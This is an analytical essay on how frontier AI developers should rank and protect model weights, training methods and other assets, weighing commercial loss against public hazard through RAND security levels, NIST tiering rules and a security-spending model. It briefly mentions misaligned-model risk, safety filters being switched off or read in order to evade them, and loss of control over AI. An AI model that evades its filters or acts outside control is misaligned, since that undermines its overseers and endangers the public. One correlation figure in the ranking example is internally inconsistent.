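On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters account in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

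Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has examined the two companies' defences. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well short of what they would need against a state such as China. Anthropic's own statements support at least her second point. In August the company had acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and it did not believe that any leading developer had reached the necessary level. It did not confirm the SL-3 rating, and replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights.

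Whether SL3 is too low depends on the model. Under Anthropic's recommendations, a model that helps novices make known weapons needs protection against opportunistic thieves, which a developer near SL3 should be able to provide. The shortfall appears at the thresholds that call for SL4, where Anthropic's own dates suggest that a capability could arrive before the protection it needs. In its roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of its main package of security improvements by July 2027.

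In the same week as the report, US officials disclosed that the two companies had developed software able to break some of the encryption standards that protect banks, communications and national security information, Gupta writes. The officials' joint statement described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. Adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A state with excellent hackers might gain little from a model that is good at break-ins, but it would gain a great deal from a tool that decrypted its stolen messages. RAND's ratings cover weights, so they do not show how well either company guards that software.

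Rosen said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow research. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". The case for a requirement is that the developer pays the whole cost of moving from SL3 to SL4, while most of the harm in H would fall on other people, so a company that considered only C would stop too early.

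### Whether anyone can estimate H

H can be criticized as a guess about events that have hardly ever happened. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but there is no known case of someone stealing a model's weights and using them to kill large numbers of people, so the chance of that has to be judged. RAND interviewed 32 experts and scored the feasibility of each kind of attack by averaging their opinions and rounding the result. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and they sometimes disagreed significantly.

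Developers' estimates have changed in ways that support the objection. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic also had to correct an earlier safety report after finding that gap in its safeguards. Neither estimate was about theft, but both were judgements of the same kind. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds for a new model now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

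A developer also has an incentive to estimate H as low, because a low H means cheaper security and faster research. Sales eventually show whether its estimate of C was right, but nothing comparable tests its estimate of H until something goes wrong.

One reply is that a developer needs H only to rank assets, and many gaps are so wide that the exact figures don't matter. No reasonable estimate would rank a pricing plan above the unguarded weights of a model that can help design a pathogen. This approach works less well for comparing a small chance of catastrophe with a steady stream of lesser crimes. Suppose model A could contribute to a $1 trillion disaster and model B would certainly add $100 million of fraud. If the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand, A has an H of $1 billion and belongs in the stricter tier. If it is one in a hundred thousand, A's H is $10 million and B should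 rank higher. Experts could easily disagree that widely about the chance of the disaster.

Another reply is that developers can measure part of H even if they cannot measure the chance of theft. They can test a model with its safeguards off, give the same tasks to the best open-weight models, and estimate how much capability the closed model adds. They can update this estimate whenever someone releases a new open model. However, test results don't establish how much harm the added capability would cause in the world.

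Leaks can't be undone, which is a reason to err towards more protection, and RAND also suggests strong measures by default. A developer can relax excessive protection later, but may not get the chance to strengthen weak protection before a model leaks. But if a developer resolves every doubt this way, nearly everything ends up in the top tier, and the security team can no longer use the tiers to decide what to guard first.

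A developer that gives dangerous weights ordinary protection is acting as if H were small, even if it has never estimated H. If it writes down its guess, along with the attackers it assumed and the open models it used for comparison, other people can at least dispute it. Anthropic concedes in its scaling policy that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer that third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

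## Combining two rankings in one set of tiers

A developer that has estimated C and H for its assets has two rankings, but a file usually carries only one label. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the developer could use either to set its tiers. The example below shows how much the rankings can differ.

### Eight assets, ranked twice

Both rankings are illustrative. They reflect one plausible judgement about an imaginary developer, and a real company might order some assets differently.

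| Asset | Rank by commercial loss | Rank by hazard | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Training recipe | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Business plan | 3 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Product code | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| User conversations | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Superseded weights | 6 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Unpublished vulnerability finding | 7 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Dangerous-capability test set | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

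Superseded weights rank second by hazard because replacing a model does not make the old one less capable. The vulnerability finding and the test set earn the developer almost nothing, but both could directly help an attacker. User conversations rank low by hazard because H includes only serious harm to the public, while their sensitivity under privacy law depends on the harm to the people they describe.

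The training recipe is the hardest asset to place in a tier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights work at once, whereas a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to train a model. But the thief can reuse the recipe for every later model. The researchers also say it is highly contested whether society gains or loses when broad improvements in AI spread.

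Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and it is close to zero if knowing an asset's place on one list says little about its place on the other. For n assets with rank differences d, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 92) / (8 × 63) ≈ −0.10

Both lists rank the new weights first, but they rank the other seven assets in roughly opposite orders, with a correlation of about −0.64. If the developer had room for only four assets in its strictest tier, only the new weights would qualify on both lists.

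The correlation depends on the judgements used to rank the assets. Someone who thinks the recipe is nearly as dangerous as the new weights could move it up to second by hazard, which would raise the correlation to 0.26. Eight hand-picked assets can't establish how the two lists relate in a real company, but they show that a developer can't safely use one list in place of the other.

### Three ways to set a tier

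One option is to give each asset the higher of its two scores. The US government follows a similar rule for its own computer systems. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires federal agencies to rate each type of information as low, moderate or high impact for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A system that holds several types takes the highest rating for each of the three, which NIST calls the high water mark.

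In one of NIST's examples, the control system of a power plant holds sensor readings and routine office records. A leak of the readings would do no harm, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so they rate high for integrity and availability. The office records rate low on all three objectives. The combined system takes the higher rating for each objective, so it rates high for integrity and availability and low for confidentiality, which the managers decide to raise to moderate. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings then applies to the whole system, so it counts as high-impact.

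NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) justifies that second step on the grounds that the three objectives depend on each other, so a failure in one usually affects the rest. For example, an intruder who reads a password file can go on to alter records. Commercial loss and public harm are not linked in this way, since a leaked price list can help a competitor without making anyone less safe. The better argument for using the higher score here is that one theft can cause both kinds of harm, and securing the same server prevents both.

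FIPS 199 also rates financial loss and harm to people on one scale. Its high level covers both "major financial loss" and harm to individuals involving loss of life. A developer that copied this scale could give a launch plan the same top rating as model weights that might help someone kill people.

A second option is to add the two scores, and a third is to give each asset two labels, one commercial and one for safety. To compare the options, suppose that first place on a list is worth 8 points, second place 7, and so on down to 1. An asset with at least 7 points goes into a strict tier, one with at least 4 into a middle tier, and the rest into a basic tier. If the developer adds the scores, it halves the sum so that the same cut-offs apply.

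| Asset | Higher score | Sum, halved | Two labels (commercial / safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier weights | 8, strict | 8, strict | strict / strict |
| Training recipe | 7, strict | 5.5, middle | strict / middle |
| Superseded weights | 7, strict | 5, middle | basic / strict |
| Vulnerability finding | 6, middle | 4, middle | basic / middle |
| Business plan | 6, middle | 3.5, basic | middle / basic |
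| Product code | 5, middle | 3.5, basic | middle / basic |
| Test set | 5, middle | 3, basic | basic / middle |
| User conversations | 4, middle | 3.5, basic | middle / basic |

Taking the higher score keeps the superseded weights in the strict tier because of their hazard. It also puts the business plan in the same tier as the vulnerability finding, although a leak of the plan could not hurt anyone outside the company. The basic tier is empty because every asset scores at least 4 on at least one list.

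Adding the two rankings moves the business plan down to the basic tier, but it also removes the superseded weights from the strict tier, only because competitors don't want them. The test set gets the lowest total, below the business plan.

Adding points based on ranks fails partly because ranks ignore the size of the gaps between assets. A developer could add dollar losses instead. A leaked business plan might cost it $50 million and harm nobody else, while theft of a superseded model's weights might cost it $20 million and the public $2 billion. The totals are $50 million and $2.02 billion, so the weights rightly rank far higher. This method requires a usable dollar figure for the public harm, and experts can disagree about that figure by a factor of a hundred.

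If each asset has separate commercial and safety labels, neither score affects the other. The business plan gets a basic safety label and a middle commercial label, which might limit it to the launch team and require confidentiality agreements from outside partners. The superseded weights get a basic commercial label and a strict safety label, so they stay on guarded servers and nobody can copy them without a second person's approval.

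The labels can also expire at different times. The plan's commercial label can expire on launch day. If the superseded weights had only one label, a manager who lowered it because the model no longer made money would also remove the safety protection.

Two labels mean more work, because staff have to learn two sets of rules and someone has to judge each asset twice. The federal rules offer a precedent, since NIST keeps a separate set of privacy controls that applies to a system whatever its security rating. Agencies can also partly reverse the high water mark by relaxing a control that serves only one objective, if the system's original rating for that objective was lower than its overall rating. They must justify the change with a risk assessment and record their reasons.

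NIST lists 56 controls that agencies might relax in this way, and just ten of them protect only confidentiality. Separate labels for commercial secrecy and safety secrecy might likewise change fewer safeguards than expected, since both are kinds of confidentiality and share most of their controls.

### What over-labelling costs

Under the higher-score rule, the developer protects some assets more heavily than either reason alone requires. The added burden depends on the tier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the lowest two of their five security levels as ordinary good practice that imposes little burden. The third level bans personal devices and removable drives for AI research. At the fourth, work on the protected material takes place on networks with no outside connection, remote staff can work only from approved fixed locations, and programmers can't use AI coding assistants that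 run on another company's servers.

The fourth level would be far too strict for a business plan. Sales staff could not look up prices at a customer's office, and outside lawyers and distributors would have to visit a secure room to read contracts that concern them.

Over-labelling can also weaken the protection of the assets that need it. The fourth level depends on having so little exposed that security staff can harden and review all of it, often by hand. It also requires an independent security assessment of each compartment. Every business plan in the strict tier takes up some of the time available for this work.

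*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on catastrophic risk, includes the argument that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety research along with capabilities research. A developer that puts its safety methods in the strictest tier for commercial reasons could therefore also delay work that would reduce H.

### How much a firm will spend

A label has little effect unless the developer pays for the safeguards it requires. A simple variation on a model by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb shows why a sensible company may pay too little. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) sets out their original model of how much a firm should invest in security.

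Suppose the firm chooses its security spending s to make this total as small as possible:

s + p(s) × (C + kH)

Here p(s) is the chance of theft once the firm has spent s. As before, C is the firm's own loss. Because p(s) already accounts for the chance of theft, H now means the harm to the public if a theft happens. The firm bears a share k of that harm. If k is 0, the firm ignores this harm, and if k is 1, it treats the harm as its own.

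In an invented example that might fit superseded weights, C = 20 and H = 2,000, both in millions of dollars. The chance of theft is p(s) = 0.2e^(−0.1s), so it is 20% if the firm spends nothing, and each extra million spent cuts the remaining chance by about a tenth.

When k is 0, spending the first $1 million lowers the chance of theft from 20% to about 18.1%. That cuts the firm's expected loss by 1.9% of $20 million, or about $0.38 million, so the spending isn't worthwhile for the firm. It would cut the combined expected loss to the firm and the public by about $38 million.

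In general, the firm should keep spending until one more million saves it exactly a million:

0.02e^(−0.1s) × (C + kH) = 1, which gives s = 10 × ln(0.02 × (C + kH))

If the result is negative, the best spending is zero.

| Share of public harm the firm bears (k) | Best spending ($m) | Chance of theft | Expected total cost to firm and public ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 404 |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 8.3% | 177 |
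| 1 | 37 | 0.5% | 47 |

The firm spends nothing until C + kH passes $50 million, which happens when k reaches 1.5%. Even a small share of the public harm therefore changes its behaviour a lot, although at 5% it still spends less than a quarter of what would be best for everyone.

These results depend on how effective security spending is. If each million dollars were only a tenth as effective, the firm would spend nothing until k reached 24%, while the best amount for the firm and the public together would be about $140 million. The problem is therefore worse when security is expensive, and the security needed to stop states is very expensive.

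*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to how widely a firm should deploy capable AI when doing so raises its losses from breaches. When part of the loss falls on outsiders, the firm in that model never deploys less than would be best for society, and it can deploy more. Both models assume the firm knows the odds, so the shortfall doesn't come from carelessness or bad forecasting.

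### What raises k

A court can raise k by making the developer pay for the harm. If only one theft in twenty led to a successful claim, and those claims recovered the victims' losses in full, liability would bring k to about 0.05. The success rate could easily be that low, because a victim would have to show that the attacker used the stolen model and that the developer was at fault for the theft.

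A company's liability is also limited by what it is worth. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who imagines a cyberattack that uses a model from Anthropic, then worth about $800 billion, to do $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic's entire value would cover 16% of the harm. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to prevent such catastrophes if prevention is costly now. Baker accepts his account of the problem but thinks "little incentive" is too imprecise. The limit on liability matters only for the largest disasters, since a company of that size could pay for the $2 billion harm in the example.

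A theft damages a company's reputation only if people hear about it. Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a hacked company may face no consequences if the public never finds out, even when the breach has harmed its users or national security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. So nobody knows how customers would react to one. A legal duty to report thefts would make reputation a stronger reason for companies to prevent them.

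Regulators can fine a company, which raises k, or require a certain level of security, which sets s directly. A minimum standard avoids the need to prove who caused the harm, but the regulator has to decide what level is worth the cost, and it knows less about the company's systems than the company does. According to a RAND study of how the US government might promote security at AI developers, competitive pressure casts doubt on self-regulation, but overly strict rules could limit innovation.

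Economists also disagree about whether weak safety regulation backfires. It does in an earlier model, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) attributes that result partly to the model leaving out competition and bargaining between the AI provider and the firms that buy from it. The newer model includes both and does not produce this effect.

Finally, the people who run a company may care about public harm for its own sake. An executive who would be horrified if a stolen model were used in an attack behaves as if k were above zero, whatever the courts do. Employees can push in the same direction by objecting, resigning or reporting poor security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at their second level.

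Conviction is hard to sustain when competitors don't share it because, as Brundage points out, a company that sharply tightens its security alone will slow down its research and its products. He suggests companies could reduce this burden by investing in security research together. In the model, that would make each million spent on protection more effective, so firms would spend on it at a lower k.

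### Is commercial interest enough?

All this would matter less if commercial interest already protected the most dangerous assets, which is somewhat plausible for new frontier weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars and describes theft as a danger both to the developer's business and to people a thief might harm by misusing the model.

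In the spending model, suppose C and H are both $2 billion. A firm that ignores harm to the public would spend about $37 million, and one that counts all the harm would spend about $44 million, so the commercial motive alone accounts for most of the spending.

The result changes when the possible harm is much larger than the commercial loss. If H is $100 billion and C is still $2 billion, the selfish firm still spends $37 million and accepts a 0.5% chance of theft. The best spending for everyone would be about $76 million, which would cut the chance to about 0.01%. Whether commercial interest is enough therefore depends on the ratio of H to C, which is likely to grow as models become more dangerous, unless their profits grow as fast.

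C also depends on who the thief is. If a criminal gang copied weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, the developer would not necessarily lose that much, because it would still have the model and few customers would switch to a gang's AI services. Commercially, a developer has most reason to fear theft by a competitor, or by a state that would pass the weights to one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place industrial espionage organisations at the third security level, so a company worried only about ordinary competitors would have little reason to go beyond it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level. This is consistent with a mainly commercial motive, but also with the companies wanting stronger security that they haven't yet managed to build.

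Other evidence suggests that companies don't always protect valuable weights well. Some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company can be secure without announcing it, so this is weak evidence about actual defences. *Closing the AI Security Gap* makes the stronger claim that security at frontier companies doesn't match the capabilities of the most advanced models they run internally. A model that a company considers too dangerous to sell may also bring in less money than one already on the market, even though it needs more protection.

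Even if commercial interest fully protected new weights, it would do little to protect the next most dangerous assets. In the example, the assets ranked second, third and fourth by hazard are the bottom three by commercial loss.

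## Business plans, product code and algorithmic insights

Competitors would pay well for a developer's business plans, product code and training methods, so the developer can easily justify keeping them secret on commercial grounds. It is less clear whether public safety is also a reason for secrecy, because the danger these assets pose to the public is small or disputed.

### Business plans

Business plans cover prices, launch dates, contracts, hiring and unfinished products. At an AI company they also cover which chips to buy, where to put them and how to get a data centre running quickly. A competitor can use nearly all of this to undercut the company's prices, outbid it for chips or launch first.

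An attacker can use almost nothing in a business plan, so the hazard H is close to zero even if disclosing the plan would cost its owner $50 million.

The exceptions are plans that help someone reach a different asset. A construction plan may show which building holds the weights, who supplies the locks and when contractors will be on site. The gang in the earlier example had a 5% chance of stealing a model's weights and could do an extra $300 million of damage with them. If the plan raises that chance to 6%, its H is 1% of $300 million, or $3 million. That hazard all comes from a few pages, so the developer can move them to a separate file with a stricter safety label.

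Leaking a launch date can also endanger the public. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that finds software flaws much faster than people can. A gang that knows of an unpublished flaw would learn from the date how long it has before defenders find the same flaw, and might attack sooner. This danger ends on launch day, as does most of the commercial value of keeping the date secret.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

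Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI in September 2025 in a case involving business know-how, source code and training methods. It accused OpenAI of hiring people who knew xAI's "key technologies and business plans", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2025).

The business know-how was xAI's speed in deploying data centres, which Sherwood News reported was its "secret sauce". xAI had built its Colossus centre in South Memphis in 122 days. It said that a senior finance executive took knowledge of the process to OpenAI. OpenAI replied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the executive had used "secret sauce" to describe the people on xAI's data centre team, and that people are not a trade secret.

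The source code claims concerned two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture. xAI alleged that Li uploaded code to a personal cloud account and that Fraiture copied code to his own device with AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature. Li accepted a job at OpenAI but never worked there. Fraiture joined OpenAI, but by xAI's own account he had deleted the code before he started. OpenAI stressed both points and argued that its recruiter had sent Li a cloud storage link for hiring paperwork.

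Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI amend it. Judges at this stage assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Even so, Lin wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She found no sign that OpenAI had told Li or Fraiture to take the code. The Daily Journal reported that xAI's lawyers had argued that they could not get such evidence until the court let them demand it from OpenAI.

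In many places a company can argue that a former employee who takes a similar job elsewhere will inevitably use its secrets. California rejects this argument because it would in effect stop people from joining competitors, as Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains.

xAI's second attempt came down to a single event. It alleged that Li had disclosed post-training techniques for its Grok 4 model in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI had earlier denied that any such presentation took place. Lin dismissed the case on 15 June without leave to amend, calling further attempts "futile", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). A lawyer's account, Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, gives two reasons. xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers would have recognised the material as xAI's trade secret, and a company that merely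 receives a secret has not unlawfully acquired it, because acquisition takes active conduct. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees.

Apple sued OpenAI the same month and alleged much more active conduct. It says interviewers used Apple's internal code names to ask candidates about unreleased products and told them to bring "actual parts". Apple has not proved this, and Mondaq notes that Apple once won a case on the principle that hiring someone who knows a competitor's secrets is not misappropriation.

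Lin never had to decide how much xAI's techniques were worth. If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used them. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be among the hardest questions in such cases. A developer in California therefore can't rely on the courts to recover know-how that leaves with an employee, but it has more control over how many employees learn it.

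### Product code

"Source code" at an AI company can mean the code for the chatbot app, the programs that run the model for customers, or the programs that train it. A competitor with the app's code could copy its features and perhaps see which ones are coming next. An attacker gains much less from the app's code, because they can't run the model without its weights.

Programmers sometimes leave passwords or access keys in product code, which could let an attacker into the systems that hold the model weights. RAND's 2024 study of weights cited a figure of 5.5 unprotected secrets per 1,000 changes saved to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Product code may also include the filters that block dangerous requests, and someone who has read a filter may find it easier to evade. The developer can reduce these risks without keeping the code secret, by replacing the keys and building filters that still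 work after an attacker has read them.

Training code belongs in the same tier as the methods it contains. A competitor that reads it learns how to build a model.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave weights, raw data and computing power out of their definition of algorithmic insights, along with general knowledge that is already public. They sort the techniques and know-how that remain into three classes:

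- Training insights improve a model before or during its main training run. They include new architectures, better ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power.
- Post-training insights improve a model after that run, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer.
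- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. Engineers can store its numbers with less precision, for example, or prompt it to reason step by step.

A failed experiment can be an insight too, and a researcher can describe it in one short call.

How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many employees need it, where it exists and whether outsiders can detect it. A competitor can see that a company's model reasons at length before it answers, but may not be able to detect a subtle training trick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend.

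The value of an algorithmic insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the insight works on other models, chips or tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage, which ends when a competitor discovers the same thing or a better method replaces it. The technique in the earlier example earned its owner $10 million a month and would stay exclusive for a year, so its commercial loss C was $120 million. If the owner expects a better method after six months, C is $60 million, even if no competitor ever finds the original.

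### The means to build many models

A thief can use a stolen algorithmic insight in every model they train afterwards, while stolen weights give them only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Someone who stole the method before its inventors published it would not have had a model to run, but could have made any language model they trained much more usable. A thief without the computing power to train models could still sell the method to someone who has it.

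Algorithmic insights also reduce the computing power a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the amount required for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company two years behind on technique would need about eight times as much computing power as the leader to match it, and stealing the leader's methods could close that gap. But the trend covers progress across the field, much of it published, so it doesn't measure the value of any one company's secrets.

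DeepSeek's models are often cited as an example of better methods making up for limited hardware. The Chinese company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which competed with leading American models on several tests. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Better methods explain part of DeepSeek's success, but less of it than the $5.6 million figure suggests.

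### How RAND set its levels

Twenty specialists contributed to RAND's levels for insights. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The specialists rated how feasible each way of stealing an insight was for five classes of attacker, and how well defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

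They listed 44 ways to steal an insight. Thirty-eight came from the 2024 study of model weights, and most of the other six work because a person can see, hear or remember an insight. These six include drawing secrets out of a researcher in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. The specialists thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

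Four of the twenty were security engineers and four were security leaders, but only one listed expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was therefore better qualified to judge how secrets leak than which secrets matter.

The insight security levels build on the levels for weights, so a company at insight level 3 also needs the level 3 protections for weights. The insight levels rely mainly on compartments, which are bodies of research that only listed people may see.

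| Level | Some of the added safeguards | How the company divides research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private AI models for internal tests; intrusion detection | No special division |
| 2 | Managed phones; exit procedures for departing staff | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it, by informal practice |
| 3 | Screening of new hires; software that flags unusual behaviour | Formal compartments with code names, access lists and their own confidentiality agreements |
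| 4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; shielded rooms; review of publications | Encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee can reach only one |
| 5 | Government-style vetting; travel restrictions; separate suppliers for different compartments | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments |

Some level 4 measures come from intelligence work. The company plants false information to trace leaks, and requires staff to take holidays so that whoever covers for them may notice something wrong. Most specialists with intelligence backgrounds considered physical measures such as shielded rooms essential for defending against states, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost.

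Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights to keep secret. They say this depends on whether an insight could enable harm, how likely others are to discover it, competition, and the overall pace and direction of AI development. They don't match safeguards to types of insight, because the same insight often exists in several forms. A company that decides alone is likely to give most weight to competition.

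### Whether spreading efficiency gains is dangerous

A general efficiency gain makes every kind of AI cheaper to build. If the method leaks, its owner clearly loses some of its lead, but the effect on public safety is much harder to judge.

One argument for secrecy is that cheaper training lets more people build dangerous models, including people who take few precautions. Cheaper training also weakens attempts to control AI by limiting computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a legal limit that prevents that capability today would have to fall to an eighth of its level within two years to keep doing so. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an international halt to the most advanced AI development and list security for algorithmic secrets among the questions researchers need to answer. They work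 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course. Others have proposed that governments classify some AI research by law.

The argument for openness is that the same gain makes useful AI cheaper for hospitals, small companies and outside researchers, including those who study safety. A method can also make models both more capable and safer. RLHF, for example, makes a model more useful and better at doing what people want. Whether developers should publish methods whose main purpose is safety is a separate question.

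Secrecy can also create dangers. Barnett and Scher rate a secretive American government project to build advanced AI as low-risk for misuse, because few others would get the technology, but high-risk for war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule. They also discuss a world in which countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. That arrangement needs security good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress, so perfect secrecy could make it less stable.

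People who think faster AI progress is dangerous will want to protect more algorithmic insights than people who think it is mostly beneficial. The disagreement matters less for insights that others will soon discover anyway, because keeping those secret changes little for the public.

### Why cheap methods may be more hazardous

An improvement to $100 million training runs is useless to someone who can't afford one, but people can apply post-training and inference methods to open-weight models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such methods might let small teams, or even individuals, make public models more capable without paying for full training.

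Two invented insights illustrate how C and H can differ. Method A cuts the cost of a training run from $100 million to $50 million, so C is high. A criminal gang still couldn't afford a run, so only states and large companies could misuse the method. Method B lets someone with $10,000 make a free model much better at planning break-ins. It may earn its owner very little, but thousands of gangs could use it, and each one adds to H.

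The training recipe ranked fifth by hazard in the earlier list. If the developer ranked its parts separately, the expensive techniques might stay near fifth while a cheap method like B moved up. Hazard depends on what a method is used for as well as its cost, since a cheap method for improving medical advice is much less dangerous than one that helps people make weapons.

Cheap methods are also harder to keep secret. Someone can often explain one in a few sentences, and researchers elsewhere may soon find it themselves because testing similar ideas doesn't take much money. Secrecy might gain the public only a few months, but that could still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix the software flaws that the method would help attackers find. RAND's concern is also a judgement about what could happen, and RAND cites no case in which someone used a stolen post-training method to cause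 serious harm.

### How laboratories restrict their research

OpenAI's "information tenting", reported in 2025, limited which colleagues could discuss a project. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI's offices now also have "tented spaces" and turnstiles, with private meeting rooms kept apart from public ones. Meta put its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

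Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff. In a filing before its stock market listing, the company said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more such applications. RAND lists planting a job candidate among 44 ways to steal an insight.

These measures resemble parts of RAND's second and third levels, but press reports give too little detail to rate any company. The Financial Times presented them as defences against foreign spies, while the 2025 reports on tenting pointed mainly to a commercial motive.

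No one has published a figure for how much this separation slows research, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the length of the delay. Suppose strict compartments cut the chance of losing the $120 million technique from 20% to 5%. The expected saving is 15% of $120 million, or $18 million. But the compartments also delay the next technique. If that one will also earn $10 million a month, and competitors will find it on the same date regardless, each month of delay costs $10 million. The compartments are then worthwhile if the delay is one month but not if it is two.

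If theft of the technique would also do $100 million of harm to the public, the compartments would prevent another $15 million of expected harm. Counting losses to both the company and the public, they would then be worth a delay of up to about three months.

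## Weights of superseded models

A superseded model is one that its developer has replaced with a stronger model, whether or not customers can still buy it. In the earlier ranking of eight assets, the weights of such a model came sixth by commercial loss and second by hazard. The gap depends on when the developer ranks the assets, because the commercial loss C and the hazard H fall at different speeds and for different reasons.

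### Two curves

C falls whenever something better or cheaper goes on sale. The developer's own next model and competitors' releases take customers from the old model, and price cuts reduce the profit from those who stay. Open-weight models also lower C. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model trailed the leading closed one by three points on a general index in September and cost 60% as much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* whether such models will turn AI into a commodity, which they think would be disastrous for the profit margins of the leading closed developers. Prices have kept falling since. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported new cuts by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax.

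Most events that reduce the commercial value of a superseded model's weights do not reduce their marginal hazard. That hazard falls only if someone openly publishes an equally good model for the dangerous task, defences improve, or the owner destroys every copy. A competitor's closed model at half the price could eliminate most of the old weights' commercial value without making them any less dangerous.

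Suppose, with invented figures, that C is $400 million on the day a model goes on sale and halves every three months. A criminal group that had the weights could do $50 million more harm each month than it could without them, until someone publishes an equally dangerous model L months after the release. If the group steals the weights after t months, the harm to the public is:

H = $50 million × (L − t), or zero once t is greater than L

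| Months since release | C ($m) | H if L = 4 ($m) | H if L = 7 ($m) | H if L = 24 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 350 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 1,050 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 900 |
| 9 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| 12 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

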